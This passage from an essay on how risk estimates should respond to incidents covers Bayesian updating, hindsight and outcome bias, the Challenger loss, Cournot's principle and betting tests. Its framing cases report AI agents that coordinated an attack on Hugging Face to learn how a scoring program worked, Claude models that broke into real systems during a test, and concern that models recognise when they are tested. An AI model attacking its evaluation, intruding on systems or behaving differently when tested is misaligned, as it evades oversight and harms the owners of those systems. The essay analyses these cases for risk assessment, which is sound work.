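Other people were more surprised. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first security incident he had felt "viscerally", and that the company had paused training. Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident* that this should have been "the most bog-standard possible expectation" for someone who had read the literature on AI risk. He would have trusted Altman more if the attack had not surprised Altman.

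This is easy to write after the event. The two facts make it quite likely that some AI system would attack its test, but we can't work out from them when or how often this would happen, and they don't obviously imply that about 1,200 agents would divide up the work on improvised message boards. METR's warning in May about small rogue deployments is better evidence that people could have foreseen something like this, because METR published it before the incident, but it didn't include a probability either.

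Alexander does accept that the first example of a danger can justify a substantial change if people really doubted that the danger existed. But Alexander thinks there had been barely any doubt that an AI system would go rogue and hack someone. Alexander also quotes Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, who warned against a different way of reading too much into the attack. Many people were concluding that current alignment training methods do not work, but Shlegeris suspected that OpenAI had not applied such training to some of the models involved. If so, the attack could not show that the training fails.

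In the weeks after the attack, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies also coordinated by signing an open letter, "Pacing The Frontier", which asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways of deliberately pacing automated AI development. The journalist Shakeel Hashim, also quoted by Alexander, thought the letter's main purpose was to create common knowledge that the American companies might be willing to stop if the others did. Alexander does not claim that the attack caused the letter, and someone could have signed it without changing their estimate of the risk.

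### Alarm that people could have expected

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith described a related mistake in 2023. People become much more worried when they try a much better AI model, even though they had expected models to improve. Carlsmith had noticed this in himself. He argued that if you think an event is likely and expect it to alarm you, you should be partly alarmed already.

A consistent person's probability today equals the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. Suppose someone at the start of 2026 gave a 40% chance to an attack like the one on Hugging Face, and would put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 10% if the attack happened and at 2% if it didn't. Their estimate at the start of the year should be 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 2%, which is 5.2%. If they said 2% and moved to 10% in July, they had left the chance of an attack out of their first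 estimate.

The same averaging limits how likely anyone should think a large rise in their probability is. Call today's probability p, and let q be the chance that it will later be at least ten times as high. Even if the later probability were zero in every other case, the average of the later probabilities would be at least q × 10p. That average must equal p, so q can be at most 1 in 10. More generally, nobody should think there is more than a 1 in x chance that their probability will grow by a factor of x or more.

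This view is quite restrictive for people with very low estimates. Carlsmith's example is the philosopher David Thorstad, who put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 0.00002%, or one in five million. Anyone with that estimate should think there is at most a 1 in 10,000 chance that it will ever rise to 0.2%. If they can easily imagine a frightening demonstration in the next few years that would raise their estimate to 1%, their present estimate is too low.

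Similarly, if someone gave an event a probability of q, its occurrence can multiply their probability of anything else by at most 1/q. An attack they thought 50% likely can at most double their estimate of catastrophe, whereas one they thought 1% likely could raise it up to a hundredfold. So whether a risk estimate already accounted for an incident depends on the probability people gave that incident beforehand.

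Some increases in a risk estimate are predictable and still reasonable. In an example that Carlsmith credits to the researcher Katja Grace, you are going down a river. You think there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and, if there is one, a 10% chance that it is big enough to kill you, so your risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will tell you. You therefore have an 80% chance of seeing no sign and raising your estimate to 10%, even though you will probably survive. But a jump to 50% at that point would need further explanation.

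Carlsmith made this mistake in print in 2021, when he gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that people would develop the relevant kind of advanced AI by then. These figures implied a risk of only about 8% if such AI arrived. He realised that he would be much more frightened than an 8% risk suggested when he faced such machines, and soon more than doubled the 5%.

He thinks people should change an old number that was simply too low, however bad the change looks, rather than defend it for the sake of consistency. But a later, more vivid reaction is not always the better one. A person who is afraid of flying will think a crash more likely once they are on the plane, but has no reason to adopt that opinion in advance. Altman's "viscerally" could mean that he belatedly recognized something he already believed, or that he was frightened without learning anything new.

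Carlsmith's argument also gives a reason to question Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low", which the company attributed to the incidents. The change is consistent if the incidents surprised the company, but Anthropic had already described both faults behind them in its system cards. If it thought in February that these faults would probably lead to an intrusion during testing, and that an intrusion would justify "low", its February rating should already have been closer to "low". How far the models went may well have surprised the company, but its reports do not include the probabilities needed to determine whether it did.

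### Experiments on hindsight

Alexander and Carlsmith describe how people should reason, while psychologists have studied how people do reason once they know the outcome. Hindsight bias is the tendency to believe after an event that it was more foreseeable than it was.

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, first published in 1975), Fischhoff gave students descriptions of about 150 words of real but unfamiliar events, such as the war between the British and the Gurkas of Nepal that began in 1814. Some students gave probabilities for four possible outcomes without knowing what happened. Others first read that one of the four had occurred, and for most of them the report was false. Among English-speaking students, those who read no report gave a British victory an average probability of 33.8%, and those who read that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Fischhoff made 24 such comparisons across all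 the events, and the average probability of the reported outcome was higher in every one, by a mean of 10.8 percentage points.

Some of this could be sensible learning, as Fischhoff acknowledges. If you have seen only a few similar wars, you can learn something from the result of another one. So in a second experiment, 80 students who had read an outcome tried to answer as they would have without it. They still gave the reported outcome 9.2 points more than students who had not read it. In a third experiment, students tried to guess the answers of uninformed students, and their guesses were 8.7 points too high. Neither group could reconstruct the earlier state of knowledge, which anyone must do to judge whether a risk estimate was reasonable when the assessor made it.

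Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed important. Students who read that the British had won gave more weight to the fact that British officers had learned caution after defeats. Investigators who review old test results after an AI incident are similarly tempted to give too much weight to one that now looks like an obvious warning.

Attempts to replicate Fischhoff's work have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a public record of replications, lists three. A 2021 study with 890 participants reproduced the second experiment. Two studies, from 2024 and 2025, failed, and the 2025 team concluded that the original had low replicability. The exact size of the effect in Fischhoff's design is therefore uncertain.

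Hindsight bias can make people learn too little as well as too much. Fischhoff points out that if we underestimate how surprising the past was, we test our beliefs weakly and find little reason to change them. This is a problem for anyone who says their estimate already accounted for the Hugging Face attack. A person who expected it and a person who only thinks so afterwards will both say they have nothing to learn. A forecast written before July would distinguish them, but memory might not. In another study Fischhoff describes, people gave probabilities for possible events on Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. They later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to the events they believed had happened.

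Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, tested hindsight in a setting closer to a risk assessment. They divided 76 Stanford students into three groups and played them roughly half-hour recordings with slides. One group heard a planning committee discuss whether a city should hire a drawbridge operator for the winter, when there were no boats, in case ice and debris caused a flood. The other two heard a trial with parallel evidence, in which the city had decided against hiring an operator and a flood had then damaged a bakery. These students had to decide whether a flood had been likely enough that the city should have hired an operator.

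According to Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* (2023), 24% of the students who did not know about the flood wanted the city to hire an operator, while 56.9% of those who did know said it should have hired one. In one of the trial groups, the judge warned the students about hindsight and told them to consider how else things might have turned out, but this made no significant difference.

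The students in the trial groups also gave higher probabilities for the flood. A small increase would have been reasonable if they had been asked how likely another flood was, since a flood in the bridge's first winter is some evidence that floods there are common. Because the students were choosing between yes and no, a modest shift in probability could also have changed many of their answers. But the legal question was what the city should have known beforehand, and the city could not have learned anything from a flood that had not yet happened. A safety team that decides against an expensive precaution can expect a similarly harsh judgment if the unlikely harm occurs.

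### Experiments on outcome bias

People can also judge a decision by its result even when they know exactly what the odds were, which psychologists call outcome bias. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five experiments. In one medical case, a man with a heart condition could have an operation that would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to go ahead. Twenty students rated the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the patient survived and −0.05 when he died.

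Toward the end of the study, Baron and Hershey asked eight of the students whether outcomes should count. Seven said no, but their ratings still depended on the outcomes.

In another experiment, 111 students each imagined a classmate who chose twice between an ordinary deck of playing cards and a deck with an unknown proportion of red cards, and who won money on red. In one version the classmate tried the unknown deck, drew a black card and switched. That was sensible, because the black card was a reason to expect fewer red ones. In another version the classmate drew a red card and switched anyway, which was less sensible. Yet when the classmate had won both times, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate make further choices and one became less willing. When the classmate had lost both times, three became more willing and 12 became less willing.

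The medical result has held up well. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each of whom saw only one version. The physician's decision got an average rating of 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. The gap was smaller, but still large, when the patient had made the decision. It also appeared among the 44 people who said that outcomes should not count, although that is a small group. The study used only one scenario, so the effect may differ in size for other kinds of decision. The evidence is weaker for ethical judgments. *Replication of Gino, Shu, and Bazerman (2010, Study 2)* reports an attempt to reproduce a finding that chance outcomes affect how ethical a decision seems, but the main planned analysis did not reproduce it.

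These experiments are good evidence that people would think worse of a risk estimate after an incident even if they knew everything the assessor had known, but they don't show that people who know less than the assessor did are wrong to think worse of it.

### When an outcome is fair evidence

Baron and Hershey told participants in their experiments everything relevant that the decision-maker knew, so the outcome gave no further evidence about the quality of the decision. They note that people judging decisions outside a laboratory often lack some of that information, and then the outcome is a clue to it. If all you know is that a space shuttle was lost, they write, it is reasonable to start from the hypothesis that someone decided badly.

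An outcome can also rightly change beliefs about similar future cases. If you draw a red card from an ordinary deck, put it back and shuffle, the chance of red on the next draw is still 1/2. But if you don't know the deck's composition and start by treating every proportion of red as equally likely, drawing one red card raises the chance of red on the next draw from 1/2 to 2/3. Most AI risk estimates are closer to the second case, since nobody has a long record from which to calculate the rates. This is a reason to expect them to change more than the estimates in Alexander's examples, even if the assessors reasoned well.

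Hershey and Baron (1992), in *Judgment by outcomes*, reconsidered when such judgments are justified, and criticised research that had not shown them to be a bias. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that this criticism relied on a probabilistic version of "affirming the consequent", the fallacy of reasoning from "if the decision was bad, the outcome will be bad" and "the outcome was bad" to "the decision was bad". This deduction is invalid. But if careless decisions lead to bad outcomes more often than careful ones do, then by Bayes' rule a bad outcome makes carelessness more probable, at least for a judge who cannot examine the decision directly.

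Outsiders who read a redacted AI risk report are largely in that position. They can examine the published argument but not the evidence the developer withheld. That evidence can matter, as when seeing withheld examples lowered METR's opinion of Anthropic's monitoring. Baron and Hershey add that outcomes are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to deceive the people judging them. AI developers have a commercial interest in appearing safe, but they also have legitimate reasons to redact, such as security, and a reader usually can't tell which motive explains a given redaction.

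Suppose a reader thinks there is a 1 in 5 chance that the redacted passages hide a serious weakness, and that an incident is twice as likely if they do. After an incident, the reader should raise that chance to 1 in 3. A reviewer who has read the passages and found no weakness there has no reason to make the same change.

Anthropic was unaware of the January intrusion when it issued its February rating, so the intrusion is evidence that Anthropic's detection methods were poor, not that it concealed something from its readers.

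As outsiders learn more about how a developer reached its estimate, they should rely less on what happened afterwards. METR's reviewers in October, for example, could fault Anthropic's argument directly, whether or not anything had gone wrong.

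## The view that one incident can refute a very small probability

In January 1986, on the space shuttle programme's 25th flight, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and its crew died. In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the official accident report, the physicist Richard Feynman wrote that NASA's working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while its managers put it at 1 in 100,000. He pointed out that at the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose only one.

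A loss within 25 flights was extremely unlikely under the managers' estimate, but unsurprising under the engineers'. Anyone who had believed the managers would therefore have been wrong to follow Alexander's advice to change their views very little after a dramatic event.

### The update after Challenger

If the chance of a loss on each flight is p, the chance of at least one loss in 25 flights is 1 − (1 − p)²⁵. That is about 0.00025 on the managers' figure and 0.22 on the engineers' figure, so a loss is about 890 times as likely if the engineers are right. Suppose an outsider had given the engineers' figure only a 1% chance of being right, which is odds of 1 to 99. After a loss, the odds become about 9 to 1, and the outsider should be about 90% confident in the engineers' figure.

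The result changes little if the outsider also takes into account that the first 24 flights were safe. The likelihood ratio falls to about 790 and the posterior to 89%.

The managers' exact figure matters more. A NASA director said in the Los Angeles Times' *Although Safer, Space Shuttle Is Still a Risky Ride* that the agency's estimate before Challenger was 1 in 10,000. With that figure the ratio is only about 89, and the same outsider ends up 47% confident in the engineers. Jones reports in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that a NASA safety analysis put the probability of a failure in the solid rocket booster at 1 in 100,000, but such a failure is only one of the ways to lose a shuttle.

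The outsider also had good reasons to doubt the managers before the accident. Feynman cites a study by Louis Ullian, a range safety officer, who counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 flights of solid-fuel rockets, or about 1 in 25. Feynman thought 1 in 50 was a fairer figure for mature designs, that special care might bring the rate below 1 in 100, and that 1 in 1,000 probably couldn't be achieved. NASA officials objected that the shuttle carried people, so its probability of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman couldn't tell whether they meant that it was close to 1 or that it ought to be. Someone who had seen the rocket data might have started with a 50% probability that the engineers were right, instead of 1%, and would have reached 99.9% after the accident.

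### What the later record adds

The loss was strong evidence against the managers' estimate, but it didn't show that the engineers' estimate was right. In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used NASA's final risk model for the shuttle, which drew on 30 years of flights, to estimate the risk of the earlier flights. According to a news report reposted by collectSPACE, the estimated chance of disaster was 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. On this analysis, the engineers underestimated the risk by a factor of about ten.

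Challenger alone could not have shown this. The probability that the first loss comes on the 25th flight is about 0.8% whether the risk per flight is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10, because the 24 safe flights count heavily against the higher figure. So although the loss nearly rules out a risk of 1 in 100,000, it doesn't help us choose between 1 in 10 and 1 in 100.

The retrospective figures are also somewhat suspect. If they are right, NASA had only about a 7% chance of getting through the first 24 flights without a loss. Hamlin's model also includes what NASA learned from the accidents, so it isn't independent evidence about them.

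NASA lost two shuttles in the programme's 135 flights, or about 1 in 68. The chance of losing two or more in that many flights is 39% on the engineers' figure and about one in 1.1 million on the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. The risk was not constant, because NASA kept changing the vehicle. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett (2014), in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, report that the redesign after Challenger cut the estimated risk by about 40%, and that a later change in how NASA applied insulating foam raised it by about 80%. But changes of this size are far too small to make the managers' figure plausible.

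### Cournot's principle

Unlike the calculation for Challenger, Cournot's principle doesn't require a rival figure to compare with the original estimate. It holds that an event of very small probability will not happen if someone singles it out in advance, so if it does happen, the estimate is discredited.

*The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (Shafer and Vovk, 2006) traces the idea to Jacob Bernoulli, who treated events of very small probability as "morally impossible" in a book published in 1713. The French mathematician Antoine-Augustin Cournot added in 1843 that only this principle connects probability theory with the world. He called it physically impossible for a heavy cone to balance on its tip, even if it is mathematically possible. Andrei Kolmogorov, who gave probability theory its modern axioms, also accepted the principle. The principle contradicts de Finetti's claim that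 no experience can prove a person's probability right or wrong.

The principle has a strong and a weak form. Under the strong form, the improbable event will not happen on the particular trial in question. Under the weak form, it will happen only very rarely over many trials. A developer who put the probability of a harm at 1 in 1,000 and then saw it occur can accept the weak form and reply that this was one of the rare occasions. The strong form rules out this defence, but anyone who applies it will sometimes reject a sound estimate.

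Anyone who uses the strong form has to decide how small a probability must be for one incident to refute it. The French naturalist Buffon counted a probability of 9,999 in 10,000 as moral certainty. The mathematician Émile Borel later proposed that people could neglect a probability of one in a million on the human scale, and 10⁻⁵⁰ on the scale of the cosmos. By either man's standard, the loss of Challenger doesn't refute the shuttle managers' estimate, which implied a chance of about 2.5 in 10,000 that NASA would lose a shuttle within 25 flights. The estimate fails Borel's human-scale test only after the second loss, and then narrowly. This seems wrong, because the first loss was already very strong evidence against the estimate, and a sharp threshold doesn't allow for degrees of evidence.

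### Betting against an estimate

Glenn Shafer's *Testing by betting* (2021) replaces the threshold with a bet. Much as de Finetti did, Shafer treats a stated probability as an offer to bet at the corresponding price. If an assessor gives an event probability p, a critic can pay $1 for a ticket that pays $1/p if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. The bet is fair by the assessor's own figures, because p × 1/p = 1. If the event occurs, the critic multiplies the stake by 1/p, and that multiple measures the evidence against the assessor. At the managers' figure, a $1 bet on a shuttle loss within 25 flights would have paid about $4,000. Nobody has to risk real money, but the critic must declare the bet before seeing the outcome.

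This multiple, which Shafer calls the betting score, is a likelihood ratio. The $4,000 is more than the 890 from Bayes' rule because an all-or-nothing ticket suits someone who is certain of a loss. A critic who accepted the engineers' figure would do better with a ticket that pays about $889 after a loss and 78 cents otherwise. This ticket is also fair at the managers' figure, and its two payoffs are the likelihood ratios of the engineers' figure to the managers' for the two outcomes. Shafer shows that every such bet implies an alternative hypothesis in this way.

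A betting score therefore gives the same information as the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. It doesn't require a prior, so it is useful when nobody can agree on one. But a critic who wants to know the probability that the assessor was wrong still has to supply a prior.

Critics can also bet repeatedly, staking whatever they have left each time, so the scores multiply. A critic who sided with the engineers and bet on each shuttle flight separately would have lost about 1% of the stake on every safe flight. After 24 flights, $1 would have shrunk to 79 cents. The loss of Challenger would then have multiplied this by 1,000, to about $790.

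It might seem that a patient critic could discredit anyone by betting for long enough and stopping at a lucky moment. Ville's inequality, which takes its name from the French mathematician Jean Ville, limits this. Suppose a critic starts with $1, makes only bets that are fair at the assessor's probabilities, and never risks going into debt. Then, if the assessor is right,

P(the critic's money ever reaches C dollars) ≤ 1/C

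To see why, suppose the critic stops on reaching C. Fair bets cannot raise the critic's average wealth above the initial $1. If the chance of reaching C is q, the critic's average wealth is at least q × C, so q can be at most 1/C. Carlsmith's limit on how often a person's probability can grow tenfold follows from the same argument. If the managers had been right, the critic who bet on each flight would have had at most about a 1 in 790 chance of ever becoming that rich, however long the programme ran.

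Shafer suggests that multiplying a critic's stake by 5 might merit attention and that multiplying it by 100 or 1,000 might be conclusive. These thresholds are conventions. In *What is Game-Theoretic Statistics?*, Shafer (2025) says that people should take a large multiple seriously only if the critic had a plausible alternative in mind, and that otherwise they can dismiss it as "a lucky stab in the dark".

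Nobody could have bet against the main AI risk ratings of 2026, because "very low" is too vague to set a price for the bet. A developer could make its estimate testable in this way by stating only an upper limit. If it said that a specified harm had less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening this year, a critic could buy tickets from it that pay out if the harm happens, at one-thousandth of the payout. The developer would have no reason to object to that price, since by its own estimate the tickets would be worth less.

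### The objection that every detailed outcome is improbable

Every exact sequence of 20 fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in 1,050,000, which is below Borel's threshold, yet one of these sequences occurs whenever someone tosses a fair coin 20 times. Similarly, some ticket wins the lottery every week. *Dynamics & Predictions in the Co-Event Interpretation* (2009), a paper on the foundations of physics, raises the same difficulty for Kolmogorov's version of Cournot's principle. If every complete history of an experiment is extremely improbable, a literal reading of the principle would rule out all of them, "and thus any reality".

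One reply is that the critic has to name the event before it happens. Shafer makes this point about lotteries in *On Testing by Imaginary Betting*, where he says that the principle needs discipline and that having to bet before the outcome provides it. Almost nobody who names a sequence of 20 coin tosses in advance will see it come up.

Another reply is that an improbable outcome counts against a hypothesis only if some reasonable alternative made it more probable. Twenty heads in a row is as improbable with a fair coin as any other sequence of twenty tosses, but a two-headed coin would make it certain. There is no such alternative for a typical mix of heads and tails.

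This second reply also works for events that nobody named in advance, as long as people don't invent the alternative explanation to fit the event. Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that someone has rigged a lottery with ten million tickets, and a stranger wins. If someone rigged it for this stranger, the win is ten million times as likely as in a fair draw. But before the draw, the 1 in 1,000 chance was spread over all ten million ticket-holders, so the chance that someone had rigged it for this stranger was ten million times smaller. The two factors cancel, and the chance that the lottery is rigged is still 1 in 1,000. If the organiser's brother wins, they don't cancel, because anyone rigging the lottery was much more likely to favour him than a given stranger.

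AI incidents usually reach the public as detailed stories. Nobody had estimated the probability that about 1,200 agents would use an improvised message board to attack Hugging Face so they could learn how a scoring program worked. Any forecaster would have given that exact story a very low probability, so its strangeness is not evidence against anyone's estimate. A fairer test is whether some broader event occurred that people had described earlier, such as the "rogue deployment" that METR defined in May.

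Even critics who name their event in advance can mislead people if they name enough events. Shafer gives the example of a scientist who tests 20 factors and finds one result that would occur by chance 5% of the time. This is like paying $1 for each of 20 tickets and winning $20 on one of them, which makes no profit. Similarly, someone who bets against a thousand sound estimates of 1 in 1,000 should expect to win about once and break even. This supports Alexander's warning about exposure. People who single out an estimate for criticism because an incident followed it should also count the similar estimates that no incident followed. For AI catastrophes this correction is probably small, because few organisations publish such estimates.

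### When the argument is probably flawed

The engineers had already offered an alternative to the managers' figure. Usually there is only a general suspicion that the assessor has made a mistake. Ord and colleagues showed how to treat that suspicion as a separate hypothesis, and their formula also works for probabilities less extreme than the one in a billion they used.

Suppose an argument puts the chance of a disaster at one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and that the disaster would have a 1 in 100 chance if so. Before anything happens, the total risk is

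0.999 × 0.000001 + 0.001 × 0.01 ≈ 0.000011

or about 1 in 91,000. Then the disaster occurs. It was 10,000 times as probable with a flawed argument as with a sound one, so the odds of a flaw go from 1 to 999 to about 10 to 1. The reader should now be about 91% sure that the argument was flawed.

The reader in this example was confident in the argument but still ends up rejecting it, because a likelihood ratio of 10,000 outweighs any ordinary level of confidence. The result depends on how high the reader thinks the risk would be if the argument were flawed. If that risk were only 1 in 10,000, the ratio would be 100 and the chance of a flaw would rise to just 9%.

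Besides retraction rates, Ord and colleagues cited simple calculation errors as a reason to think a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw optimistic. They found that hospitals get doses wrong in about 1% to 2% of administrations, even though lives depend on them. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of the statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding or copying. Programmers took nine years to find a bug in a standard Java search routine because it appeared only with very large lists. Many such errors don't affect the conclusion, so these rates don't measure how often serious flaws occur.

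Because an argument can also fail in its theory or its model, Ord and colleagues write the probability that it is sound as

P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct)

An assessor who is 99% sure of each factor should be only 97% sure of the whole argument. If the chance of a flaw in the earlier example were 3%, the disaster would raise it to more than 99%.

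These doubts set a practical lower limit on the probabilities people can justify. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) discusses fears that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, might create a black hole that destroyed the Earth. A physicist who defended its safety had spoken of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is anywhere near that reliable, so the figure applies only if the physics is right. Nobody would survive such a disaster to revise the estimate. The same is true of the worst AI catastrophes, so people have to allow for flawed arguments in advance.

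Rockets and nuclear power give some indication of how much risk a flawed assessment tends to miss. Benjamin and colleagues compared the true early risk of several technologies with the risk from causes that engineers understood at the time. They estimated that the true risk was about 5 times the understood risk for the shuttle just before Challenger, about 3 times for the Atlas rocket, and about 10 times for the Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets. The Delta rocket, which its designers developed from an earlier model by replacing the unreliable parts, had almost no hidden risk. For nuclear power, a major American study had predicted one core meltdown in 20,000 reactor-years. Three occurred in the first 15,000 or so reactor-years worldwide, about four times the predicted rate.

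If a careful assessment is typically off by a factor of 3 to 10, one event is only modest evidence against it. Suppose someone thought it equally likely that such an assessment was right or too low by a factor of 5. After an event in a single trial, their probability that it was too low would rise from 50% to 83%. That is a real change, but an assessment too low by a factor of 5 would still be roughly the right size. There is much less evidence about the accuracy of claims as extreme as one in a million. The shuttle managers' figure is a discouraging example, since the final record was more than 1,000 times worse.

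### How far one event should move the forecast

In Alexander's example of laboratory leaks, a person's forecast rises from about 21% to a little under 28%. In the example of the flawed argument, another person's rises from 1 in 91,000 to about 1 in 110. Both people use Bayes' rule correctly, and the same formula gives both answers.

Let p be the unknown chance of the event in one trial. Write E[p] for the average of all the values that p might have, weighted by how probable the person thinks each value is. E[p] is then the person's forecast for the first trial. If the event occurs, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight on each value by p/E[p], because a value that is twice as high made the event twice as likely. The forecast for the next trial is the average of p under the new weights:

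new forecast = E[p × p/E[p]] = E[p²]/E[p]

The variance of p, which measures how spread out its possible values are, equals E[p²] − E[p]². So the formula can also take this form:

new forecast = E[p] + Var(p)/E[p]

The event raises the forecast by the variance of p divided by the old forecast. If the person is certain of p, the variance is zero and the forecast stays the same. If the possible values of p are very spread out compared with their average, the forecast rises a great deal.

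| Example | Possible values of p | Forecast before | After the event | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory leak, per decade | 33% or 10%, equally likely | 21.5% | 27.7% | 1.3 |
| Red card from an unknown deck | Anything from 0 to 1, equally likely | 50% | 66.7% | 1.3 |
| Disaster with a possibly flawed argument | One in a million (99.9% likely) or 1 in 100 (0.1% likely) | 0.0011% | 0.91% | 830 |

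The standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about half the average for the laboratory leak and about 29 times the average in the flawed-argument example. In the second case, almost all of the forecast comes from a small chance that the risk is much higher than stated, and once the event happens, that possibility becomes the leading explanation.

Alexander's advice therefore works for people who already know the rate to within a small factor, or who had given serious weight to a high rate. It fails for people whose forecast was tiny because they had trusted one argument. Someone could object that they were certain the rate was one in a million and gave no weight to any other. Under the formula, they should then never change their mind, however many disasters occur. Hardly anyone would accept this about themselves, and few people could justify that much certainty when flaws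 are as common as Ord and colleagues found.

It helps if assessors record the spread along with the forecast. Two assessors can both estimate 1 in 1,000, even if one has watched thousands of similar systems and the other has read a single persuasive report. Their forecasts should be very different after an incident, but without a record, each can claim to have started with whichever spread is now convenient.

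The formula assumes that the next trial carries the same risk as the last one. But NASA redesigned the shuttle's boosters after Challenger, and an AI developer would presumably fix something after an incident too. The formula therefore estimates the risk of the old system, and the forecast for a repaired system may be lower.

### Evidence from running without incident

If an incident should raise a forecast, a period without one should lower it. The same reasoning gives the forecast after a trial in which nothing happens:

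new forecast = E[p] − Var(p)/(1 − E[p])

The forecast rises more after an event than it falls after a trial without one, and the ratio of the rise to the fall equals the odds against the event. In Alexander's example, the forecast rises by about 6 points or falls by less than 2. In the flawed-argument example, the rise is about 91,000 times the fall.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but had significant objections to the reasoning. Anthropic had relied on tests that the model might have recognised as tests, and had offered little evidence about the upper limit of what the model could do on its own. The review also used the weeks that had passed without an incident as evidence, which partly made up for these weaknesses.

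Anyone who becomes more confident in a model after quiet weeks must become less confident after an incident, rather than call it bad luck, because the same rule for updating on evidence requires both changes. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious hidden problem. The chance of a major incident in the first weeks is 20% if the problem exists and 0.5% if it doesn't. The reviewer's estimate then falls to about 4.1% if the weeks are quiet and rises to about 68% if there is an incident. The average of these two results, weighted by how likely each was, is the original 5%.

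The shuttle shows that one failure can be much stronger evidence than many successes. The 24 safe flights before Challenger was lost together favoured the managers' estimate over the engineers' by a factor of only 1.27, while the loss favoured the engineers' estimate by a factor of 1,000. Feynman complained that officials had used the safe flights as an argument for flying again with the same known weaknesses, and he compared this to taking comfort from a safe first shot in Russian roulette.

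Software engineers have studied how much a record of running without failure can prove. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini took up the question because some safety-critical systems were supposed to fail less than once in a billion hours, as they later recalled in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that they concluded, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993), that nobody can confirm such a figure for software.

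Showing that a failure probability is very small takes a very long run without failures. Suppose someone starts out treating every possible chance of failure per trial, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After n trials without failure, the chance of getting through another m is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After the shuttle's first 24 flights, this person would have put the chance of no loss in the next 25 at only 50%. If a system has to run for a billion hours, they would need to see it run for about a billion hours (114,000 years) without failure before giving it even odds of success. Under ordinary statistical testing, NASA would have needed about 300,000 safe flights in a row, or one a day for 820 years, to show with 95% confidence that the shuttle's risk was below 1 in 100,000.

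A very small probability almost always comes from an argument about how the system works rather than from a record of trials, and that argument can fail in all the ways Ord and colleagues describe. A single incident can therefore do a lot to discredit the estimate, because there is no record of trials to weigh against it.

AI models collect exposure much faster than shuttles because millions of people can use one at once, but these uses are not independent trials. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) examines what happens when an assessor can't rule out that tests resemble one another. On the most cautious assumptions that fit the assessor's beliefs, confidence in the system grows at first as it passes more tests, then peaks and falls towards zero. This is because a very long perfect run may be better evidence that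 the tests keep checking the same thing than that the system is nearly perfect. METR's worry about models that recognise tests is a version of this problem, since a million tests that a model recognises could show only how it behaves when it detects that it is being tested.

The conditions under which a system is observed matter as well as the number of observations. *CUBICS* (2026), a paper on self-driving vehicle safety, treats proving a vehicle safe from mileage alone as infeasible, and estimates failure rates separately for different situations. Similarly, a billion everyday conversations provide little evidence of how a model behaves in a cybersecurity test with an accidental internet connection, which is where the Claude models broke into real systems.

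A quiet period is also weaker evidence when incidents can go undetected. METR was writing about public use, and those weeks may have been free of major incidents. But Anthropic took about seven months to notice the January intrusion by an early version of the same model. If the reviewer in the earlier example thought that half of all major incidents would go unnoticed at first, the quiet weeks would lower the 5% only to about 4.5%.

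## The view that an estimate is tested by the causes an investigation finds

People who hold this view judge a risk estimate by listing its premises and finding out which of them were true. Suppose two factories publish the same risk estimate and have the same accident. In one, every safeguard was as reliable as the assessors said, but by bad luck they all failed on the same day. In the other, somebody had disconnected a safeguard years before. Investigators can tell these cases apart, but someone who knew only about the accident could not.

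In the earlier example of a developer who estimated the probability of a harm at 1 in 1,000, an outsider ended up 51% confident that the developer had overlooked something. Suppose investigators then look for the oversight. If there was one, they have an 80% chance of finding it, and if there wasn't, they have a 10% chance of wrongly reporting one. Their findings can count for or against the developer. A report of an oversight should raise the outsider's confidence from 51% to about 89%, and a report that finds none should lower it to about 19%.

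### How premises become a number

Engineers who estimate the risk of rare accidents often use two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a loss of cooling, and splits at each safeguard according to whether it works. The probability of a path through the tree is the product of the probabilities along it. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of a safeguard to the broken parts and human errors that could cause it. If two parts must both fail, and their failures are independent, analysts multiply the probabilities. If either failure is enough, they add them as an approximation.

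Suppose a plant loses its main cooling about once a year. It has two backup pumps, either of which can cool the core alone, and each fails to start 1 time in 100. If the failures are independent, both pumps fail 1 time in 10,000, and core damage should occur about once in 10,000 years.

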